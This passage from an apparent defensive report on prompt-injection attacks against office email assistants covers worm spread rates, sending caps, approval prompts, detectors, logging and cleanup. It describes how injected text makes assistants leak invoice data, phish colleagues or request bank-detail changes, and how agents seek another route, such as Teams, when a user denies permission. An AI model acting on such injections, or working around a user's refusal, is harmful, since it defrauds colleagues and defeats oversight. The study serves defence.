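The other two are laboratory rates. Matsuoka reports that, in one configuration, Morris II, the worm for simulated email assistants, compromised a new assistant with about one in five of the messages it generated. This is a rate per message, so the cap of 4 assumes that each message goes to one person. The 0.63 is AgentWorm's overall success rate with up to three attempts at each target, and Zhang and colleagues expect lower rates in real use. Neither figure is a good reason to limit an office assistant to writing to one colleague a day.

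AgentWorm points to a gap in caps on distinct recipients, which allow any number of attempts on the same person. The success rate on the first attempt averaged about 46%, which would allow a cap of two recipients. A company might therefore also limit how many unanswered messages an assistant can send to one colleague.

The last column of the table shows the danger of setting the cap just under 1/*p*. With a cap of 541, R is 541/542, and the outbreak takes over an average of 542 accounts before it dies out, if the organisation has that many. Halving the cap to 271 reduces the expected total to two, including the first account. For the most efficient attacker of 2018, the equivalent cap is 13.

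A daily limit isn't the same as *c*, either, because an attacker who stays just below the Strict preset for three days reaches almost 2,400 people without triggering it. According to Microsoft's *Configure outbound spam filtering policies*, reaching the limit by default notifies administrators and blocks the user until the following day. If nobody acts on the notification, a hijacked assistant can then start sending again. The CIS benchmark recommends blocking the account with no automatic release, so the assistant can't resume sending until someone unblocks it.

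### Using the time that a delay buys

Some limits only delay messages. Exchange Online, for instance, holds anything above 30 messages a minute and sends it in the following minutes. Balthrop and colleagues note that throttling slows an infection without eliminating it, which is often enough if people use the extra time to respond. By their estimate, a throttle could have stretched a day of the Nimda worm's spread to more than a year, long enough to write and install a fix.

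Suppose that Alice's hijacked assistant tries to phish 600 colleagues in an office and succeeds at the median rate from 2018. If it writes to them all at once, R is about 1.1. If a throttle limits it to 20 colleagues an hour and the security team disconnects it after five hours, it reaches 100 and R falls to about 0.18. But if nobody notices, it reaches all 600 after 30 hours and R is still about 1.1. A delay therefore helps only if something prompts somebody to look before all the messages have gone out. A long queue could be that prompt, as it was in the virus throttle.

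### Attacks that need only one recipient

Sending limits work best against attackers who depend on volume, as most of those detected in 2018 did. Ho and colleagues thought attackers might try to avoid detection by writing to only a few people, but that the conversion rate might then be too low to make the attack worthwhile. This argument is weaker if an assistant can tailor each message with almost no effort.

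Payment fraud barely depends on volume. One message to Bob about one supplier could cost the company more than hundreds of stolen passwords. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $123,000. An attack like this doesn't spread, so its R is zero, and any cap that lets the assistant send email would allow it.

### How much limiting a business will tolerate

Companies have repeatedly objected to limits far looser than those in the calculation. Microsoft raised its daily limit from 1,500 recipients to 10,000 in response to customer feedback, according to Microsoft Tech Community. In January 2026, Microsoft announced in *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) that it had dropped a planned limit on external recipients per mailbox because customers said it created "significant operational challenges".

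Internal limits can also disrupt legitimate email. In *Exchange Online recipient limits*, ArjanBroekhuizen (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum about a user who had exceeded the internal limit after emailing 999 colleagues in a day. The options were to spread the emails over several days or change the policy. Tenable acknowledges that the CIS limits may block legitimate users and take up administrators' time, but attributes this mostly to poorly planned mass mailings. Some organisations do work within such limits. The University of Idaho allows employees 500 recipients an hour and 1,000 in total, and accounts without multi-factor authentication may have a much stricter limit (*What are the service limits with Exchange Online?*).

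That last arrangement suggests giving assistants a much lower limit than people. A human resources manager may have to write to 900 colleagues about holiday entitlements, but an assistant rarely needs to do so unsupervised. If the assistant has its own mailbox, the mail system could enforce a cap of 25 new recipients a day. If it works through Alice's account, the mail system may be unable to distinguish its messages from hers, so the cap would have to be in the software that gives the assistant access to her mail. The company could set a lower cap if messages over it were delayed rather than refused, since a delay would probably annoy people less.

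### Asking Alice first

Requiring approval before sending could stop the single message that a cap lets through, but products handle approval differently. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial products in May and June 2026. Claude, Claude Cowork and OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked the user by default, though they also seemed to use an AI reviewer for some actions. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for explicit approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser. ChatGPT might therefore be able to send email through a webmail page in that browser without the prompt that chat mode would show.

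These defaults may have changed since June, and Microsoft's Copilot, the subject of much of the evidence about offices, wasn't among the five. Michael and Roesner conclude that users of commercial agents tend to have to either make frequent decisions or trust an automatic reviewer they can hardly inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from researchers. None combined low user effort with formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on AI.

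People tire of frequent approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the incidents, often because the user had switched off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Both studies concern technical work, where an agent may ask for approval far more often than an email assistant would, and incident reports can't show how often people approve harmless actions without trouble. Still, an assistant handling a busy inbox could easily produce 50 prompts a day, nearly all for harmless messages, and that kind of routine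 teaches people to click "yes" automatically.

Rejecting one message may not stop the attack. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed when a user denies permission. If Alice rejects an email to Bob, an assistant still following the injected instructions might try to reach him on Teams. Rejecting a suspicious message should therefore pause the whole task.

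Approval also depends on who is approving. If a criminal has logged in as Alice, the criminal sees the prompt and approves it.

### What the approver needs to see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the design of the approval prompt matters. Their main example is close to Bob's line of work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into the report, then ask permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

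The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
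| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect in one sentence, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice data, seemed to help further. But the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase), so the added effect could easily be zero. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers with either of the two fullest prompts approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

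Even the best prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If approvals in an office worked the same way and each covered one recipient, an attack's R would fall from 3 to about 1.7 with the short description and 0.7 with the best prompt. The design of the prompt could therefore determine whether an outbreak grows. A single approval for a message to 500 people would give much less protection, because one mistake would expose all 500.

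The study probably overstates how well approval works in one respect. Half the requests were unsafe and the session lasted about 20 minutes, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert and little time to get tired. Alice might see one bad request in several thousand. But she knows what she asked her assistant to do, whereas the volunteers were judging somebody else's instructions.

For an email, the approval prompt should show the full text and who will receive it, including the number of people behind a group address. In OpenAI's simplest example of a self-replicating injection, the assistant quoted the incoming message in its reply, and a preview of the first few lines would have missed the injection. The prompt should also show where the request came from, which may matter most. Alice could easily approve a plausible note to Bob about a supplier's bank details, but she would be less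 likely to do so if the prompt showed that the assistant had written it because of an email from an unknown outside address, not at her request. Like any provenance record, that information has to come from software outside the assistant's control. The approval should cover only that exact message, as in the single-use permissions that He and Yu propose.

Hossain and colleagues also tested such a recorder without any people. It caught 89% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%. The agent completed only slightly less of its legitimate work. The results aren't directly comparable with the volunteers' decisions, but they suggest letting software handle clear violations so that Alice can focus on the doubtful ones.

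Better prompts take more of Alice's time. At 50 prompts a day, the short description would take her about 14 minutes and the best prompt about 28. If she were as cautious as the volunteers, she would also wrongly refuse about seven legitimate messages a day instead of four. An employee who got an assistant to save time on email might well turn the prompts off.

### Drafts, approved recipients and a phone call

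Draft-only access is stricter than approval. The assistant can write a message, but only Alice can send it, and she has no "always allow" button to press when she is tired. In Zha and Wang's test, removing permission to send also kept the agent from passing on an injection. The restriction would have to cover every way of reaching people, including chat, file sharing and calendar invitations, which can go to as many as 5,000 recipients in Exchange Online. It also makes the assistant much less useful, since it can't send anything overnight or while Alice is in a meeting. Alice could still send a bad draft after a quick glance, so each draft needs the same information about its source as an approval prompt.

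An internal allow-list, which names the colleagues the assistant may write to without asking, is less of a burden. Unlike a daily limit, it doesn't reset every morning, so an assistant with five names on its list can reach only those five people however long the hijack lasts. At the rate of the most efficient attacker in 2018, that would give an R of about 0.19. At AgentWorm's rate, R would be about 3, so a short list isn't enough if the recipients' assistants are easy to hijack.

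A list that allows everyone in the company might stop the assistant from leaking documents to outsiders, but it would still permit the messages this attack needs. Even a short list would probably include Bob if he and Alice work together, and the invoice example shows that approving a recipient doesn't make a message safe. Varonis recommends a sensible compromise, in which a person approves the assistant's first message to anyone new. Messages to people on the list could then go out without approval unless they contain links, attachments or payment details.

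The company can require Bob to phone a supplier before he changes its account number, using a number from the company's existing records, not from the message. Phoning Alice instead would expose a message that she never sent, but if a criminal had broken into the supplier's mailbox, she might believe the false details and confirm them. Email or Teams doesn't count as a second channel if an assistant can reply there. The rule should also apply when the new details come from a summary by Bob's own assistant.

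Calling a supplier to confirm new bank details works whether the false request comes from a hijacked assistant, a stolen account or an outside impostor, and nobody has to work out which. It also interrupts far less work than approving every email, because suppliers change their bank details only occasionally. If a call costs $10 of Bob's time, preventing one loss of the average size reported to the FBI would pay for about 12,000 calls. A call to the real payee would probably also have stopped the $247,500 transfer in Barracuda's simulation. However, these calls don't stop an attack from spreading or protect passwords.

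## How can such messages be detected and the compromise removed?

Sending limits and approvals still let some phishing messages through, so a company also has to detect attacks in progress and clean up after them. Detection is hard because these attacks are rare and the messages look ordinary. Cleanup can take longer than after a simple account takeover, because the text that hijacked the assistant may still be in its user's mailbox or files.

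### A detector for lateral phishing

Ho and colleagues built a detector that needs only a company's past email. It looks for phishing emails with malicious links, which made up 98% of the phishing emails in their data. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, classifies each email using five features. Each feature's weight shows how much the model relied on it.

| Feature | Weight |
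|---|---|
| How obscure the least popular linked website is worldwide | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | 0.34 |
| How closely the recipients match a group some employee wrote to in the past month | 0.17 |
| Whether the text contains any of about 150 phrases common in phishing | 0.06 |
| How often employees linked to the same site in the past month | 0.01 |

The two recipient features make up about half the total weight, and wording has very little. The last feature adds almost nothing because a site that is obscure worldwide is usually rare in the company's email too.

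The team trained the detector on email from 52 organisations between April and June 2018, then tested it on email from all 92 between July and October. The detector found 96 of the 110 known incidents in the test period (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. Over all seven months it missed 22 incidents, but 12 of those used attachments, which it was not designed to catch. The true detection rate is probably lower than 87.3%, because the 110 don't include attacks that neither a user nor any detector noticed.

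### Why most of the alarms were false

The detector raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails, or about 3.6 per million. That sounds excellent, but there were only about 1.3 known incidents per million emails. Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, was therefore low:

precision = 96 / (96 + 316) = 23.3%

Catching more attacks would hardly have improved the detector's precision. Even if it had found all 110 incidents, its precision would have been only 26% with the same number of false alarms. To reach 90% precision while still catching 96 incidents, it could have raised no more than about 11 false alarms, or one for every eight million emails.

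Targeted attacks on companies are generally hard to detect, according to *Thwarting Sophisticated Enterprise Attacks* (Ho, 2020). A single organisation may face one only every few months or years, amid much harmless activity that also looks unusual. Many attacks are never discovered, so there are few confirmed examples to train a detector on.

Even with low precision, the workload can be light. The 412 alarms were spread over 92 organisations and four months, or about one per organisation per month. Nearly half the organisations had no false alarms, while three had about 60% of all false alarms. Most security teams could easily check one alarm a month, even if three in four were false.

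### Checking the supposed author

Another approach is to check whether an email resembles its sender's usual behaviour. *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) presents IdentityMailer, a system that learns each user's writing style, usual contacts and sending times. It compares these with other people's habits to find what distinguishes the user, and checks every email before it is sent.

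For users with at least 1,000 sent emails, IdentityMailer caught about 90% of attack emails, but it also flagged one in 12 of the user's own emails. With 8,000 sent emails, that rate fell to one in 58. Ho and colleagues put the false positive rate at 1–10% and call it untenable. At 1%, the emails in their test would have produced about 874,000 false alarms.

This criticism is fair if security staff have to investigate every alarm, but Stringhini and Thonnard intended the system to check with the sender instead, for instance by sending a code to their phone. They cite an average of 33 emails a day for an office worker, so a user would have to confirm between one email every two days and nearly three a day. Alice might tolerate the lower rate. The check could also work against a hijacked assistant if the assistant can't answer it and Alice can see what she is confirming.

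IdentityMailer did poorly when it used writing style alone, wrongly flagging 22% of emails from users with 1,000 sent emails. One reason is that most work emails are short. Identifying an author reliably takes roughly 250 words, and 78% of the emails in the test had fewer. The attack emails in the main test were existing spam and phishing, relabelled as if each user had sent them. An assistant that drafts from Alice's past correspondence would probably be harder to catch.

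*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) reports much better figures for BEC-Guard, a Barracuda product. BEC-Guard first checks whether an email uses an employee's name with an address that isn't normally theirs, then examines the text and links of the emails it flags. The first check alone had a precision of only 11.7%, but the two stages together caught 96.9% of labelled attacks with 98.2% precision and one false alarm per 5.3 million emails.

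Attacks were about 17 times as common in BEC-Guard's data, which partly explains the difference from the lateral phishing detector. If they had been as rare as lateral phishing, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 87%. That is still very good, but BEC-Guard solves an easier problem. It looks for outsiders pretending to be employees, and Cidon and colleagues say it doesn't cover account takeover. A message from Alice's real address would pass the first check.

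Neither detector would be likely to catch a plain request for Bob to change a supplier's bank details. The address BEC-Guard checks would be correct, and the lateral phishing detector needs a link. Cidon and colleagues examined a sample of 3,000 BEC attacks and found that about 60% had no link. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) likewise describes BEC emails as often "clean", with language that resembles ordinary internal business and no malicious link or attachment.

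### Signals from the assistant

A hijacked assistant that writes in Alice's style to a few of her usual contacts weakens most of the signals these detectors use. However, it may leave records that a criminal typing in her mailbox would not.

| Signal | Criminal using Alice's mailbox | Alice's hijacked assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Login from an unfamiliar place | Likely | None |
| New rule that hides or deletes email | Likely | Possible if the assistant can create rules |
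| Unusual number or mix of recipients | Likely | Weak if it writes to a few usual contacts |
| Writing unlike Alice's | Possible | Weak |
| Outside text read shortly before sending | Usually no record | Recorded if the company logs what the assistant reads |
| Unusual sequence of tool calls | None | Recorded if the company logs tool calls |
| Message that no request from Alice explains | Hard to establish | Visible if the company keeps her requests |

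A tool call is a model's request to other software, such as to search a mailbox or send an email. A security team could look for unusual sequences of these calls, as it already does with people's logins. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that learns what is normal for each person and program, then flags new connections, unusual volumes and events in an unexpected order. The paper argues that this is the only way to detect an attacker who has a valid login and uses only the company's ordinary software.

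It is hard to decide what is normal for an assistant. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) points out that agents are non-deterministic, so the same request can lead them to use different tools in a different order. An assistant that hasn't been hijacked may therefore look unusual quite often, and its behaviour may also change after its developer updates the model.

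*TraceAegis* (2025) presents a detector that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A company can collect these at a gateway without access to the model, so the detector should suit a company that buys its assistant from somebody else. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis's detector achieved an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and detection rate, above 0.94 out of 1. However, the detector needs labelled templates for each kind of task, and new kinds may arrive in Alice's inbox every week. Another detector, MindGuard, spotted tampered tools with an average precision of 94–99%, but it needs access to the model's internal workings, which the buyer of a commercial assistant usually lacks.

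These scores may also fall sharply in an office because attacks are rare, the same reason most alarms about lateral phishing were false. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of hijacked tasks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If one task in 100,000 is hijacked, only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real. The similarity detector for Morris II has the same weakness.

Looking for messages that no request explains is probably more promising, because it targets the hijacking itself. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detectors that rely on explicit signals from those that judge an agent's behaviour against its task. The second kind could flag a case where Alice asked for a summary of her inbox and her assistant emailed Bob about bank details. This would be harder if she had told the assistant to deal with whatever came in. A detector that is itself a language model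 may also read the injection.

The record of what the assistant read is important because a prompt injection reaches the assistant through content it reads. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that work comparing agents' tool calls with reference examples often ignores reads, because they don't change anything in the system. That may be reasonable when checking whether an agent completed a task, but not when investigating an injection. *AgentSpy* also argues for observing the agent from outside its process, because the agent's own record may omit what its helper scripts do.

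### Telling Alice's actions from her assistant's

Once Bob reports a suspicious message, an investigator has to find out whether Alice, her assistant or a criminal sent it. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* works through a test case from May 2026 in which an agent sent an email about an invoice on a user's behalf.

The mail system's log identified both the user and the agent, but the network address in it belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't show where the request had come from. Graeber found the original address by matching this record to a log of requests to Microsoft's programming interface. The sign-in log listed the agent's name and the permissions it had received. Even with all three logs, Graeber had to infer from a combination of fields that the agent was acting for the user, because Microsoft doesn't label this.

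These logs identify the sender but not the reason for sending. To find the reason, an investigator needs to know what the assistant had read. Microsoft says its audit records for Copilot show which emails and files Copilot accessed, which agent and plugins were involved, and whether it detected an injection in any of those items. An investigator could see from them that Alice's assistant opened an outsider's email a minute before it wrote to Bob. The timing wouldn't prove that the email caused the message, but it would be a reason to examine that email.

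Audit logs don't store the full text of prompts and responses, so investigators have to retrieve it with separate tools, according to TechInformed's report on a Copilot investigation playbook that Microsoft published in June 2026. The playbook also treats a warning about a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules, as a possible sign of an attack, not confirmation of one. If people can use an agent without logging in, it may be impossible to tell who asked it to do something.

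A company should also check that the logs exist before it needs them. Microsoft includes Copilot records in its standard auditing, but says customers must turn on and pay for records of many other companies' AI applications, which it keeps for 180 days. Microsoft describes the Copilot records as covering interactions with a user, so the company should test whether they also cover tasks started by an incoming email. Microsoft scheduled the general release of further monitoring of agents' activity to customers with certain licences for between mid-June and the end of July (Microsoft (2026)), so many companies will have little experience with it.

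Even documented logs can have gaps. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to record four kinds of administrative change, including changes to who could use an agent and whether it logged its conversations. Microsoft fixed this by October 2025, but logging for two of the four later became unreliable again and still was in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. So an investigator who finds no record of a change can't be certain that nobody made one.

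The most useful log would link, for each task, what started it, what Alice asked for, what the assistant read, which tools it called, what it sent and to whom, and any changes to its memory or settings. Without those links, an investigator has to match separate records by time, which is much harder when the assistant handles several emails at once.

### Stopping the attack and undoing it

In its January 2026 advice, Microsoft explains that resetting an employee's password doesn't reliably shut out a thief who has stolen the employee's login session, because that session has already passed the login checks. The thief may also have added a new way to pass multi-factor authentication, such as one-time codes sent to the thief's own phone, which can let them back in even after the company has changed the password and ended every session.

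A new password doesn't stop a hijacked assistant either. The company often won't know at first whether it is dealing with a stolen session or a hijacking, so it makes sense to address both, in this order:

1. **Stop the sending.** Microsoft recommends disabling a compromised account until the investigation is over. If the assistant has its own account, disabling Alice's won't necessarily stop it, so the company has to disable the assistant's account as well. It should also pause any tasks that run on a schedule or start when an email arrives.

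2. **Revoke sessions and tokens.** NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, likewise advises signing out of every session after a password change. Administrators should then remove unfamiliar multi-factor devices, administrative roles and applications that Alice's account has approved. Her approval of the assistant is separate from her login session, so they need to review that too. Some older programs use separate "app passwords", which Microsoft says stay valid after a normal password reset.

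3. **Remove mailbox rules and forwarding.** A rule may be hiding replies from Alice or sending copies of her email to the attacker. Microsoft includes hidden rules in this check.

4. **Recall the messages.** In the energy-company case, Microsoft used an automatic purge to find the campaign's emails and act on them after delivery. The company should keep a copy for the investigation and also remove any chat messages and shared files that the assistant wrote. Deleting the message won't help if Bob has already changed the bank details.

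5. **Warn the recipients.** Microsoft advises checking the sent items and telling contacts about the compromise. The mail server's own record is a better source for the list of recipients, since Alice's sent folder may be incomplete. The warning should come from an account that neither Alice's assistant nor the attacker can use, and it should tell people what to undo as well as what to delete.

6. **Inspect the assistant.** This covers its memory, saved instructions, settings, add-ons, scheduled tasks and the files it can read. Microsoft notes that changes to an agent's content and settings can affect its security and behaviour, which is why Copilot Studio logs them.

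The first five steps mostly extend what companies already do about stolen accounts. The last step is new, and mistakes in it could restart the attack.

### Why a cleaned assistant can be hijacked again

Suppose the company deletes the message to Bob and clears the assistant's memory, but leaves the outsider's email in Alice's inbox. The next time she asks for help with her email, the assistant may read the same injection and follow it again. Copies could remain in quoted replies, calendar entries, shared documents or Bob's mailbox. The company therefore has to trace the injection to its source and search every mailbox and shared folder for it. Other employees may have received the same email, even if their assistants haven't opened it yet.

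The assistant's own storage may hold malicious instructions in more places than an administrator expects. On each of the three platforms they studied, Zha and Wang found between 8 and 12 places where an agent could save text that it would later load into the model. Restarting the assistant won't necessarily remove these instructions, as the AgentWorm tests showed.

Zha and Wang's labelling of untrusted text also helps with cleanup. The label extends to everything a model writes after reading such text, and the model can't remove the label from its own output. By this rule, asking Alice's assistant to find and delete the bad entries in its own memory is unsafe, because the injection may affect how it does this. A summary the assistant wrote after reading the outsider's email is also suspect, even if it looks harmless.

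It is safer to restore the instructions and settings from a known clean copy and to check the remaining files with ordinary software. Zha and Wang allow such software to read a suspect file if it returns only a limited result, such as whether the file matches an approved version, and never the text itself. The same precaution applies to an AI tool that helps with the investigation, since it could follow an injection in the evidence.

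If the company can tell from its logs when the assistant first read the injection, it can restore the assistant's memory from just before then and lose only what came later. Otherwise, the safest choice is to erase the memory completely, and Alice will have to teach the assistant her preferences again.
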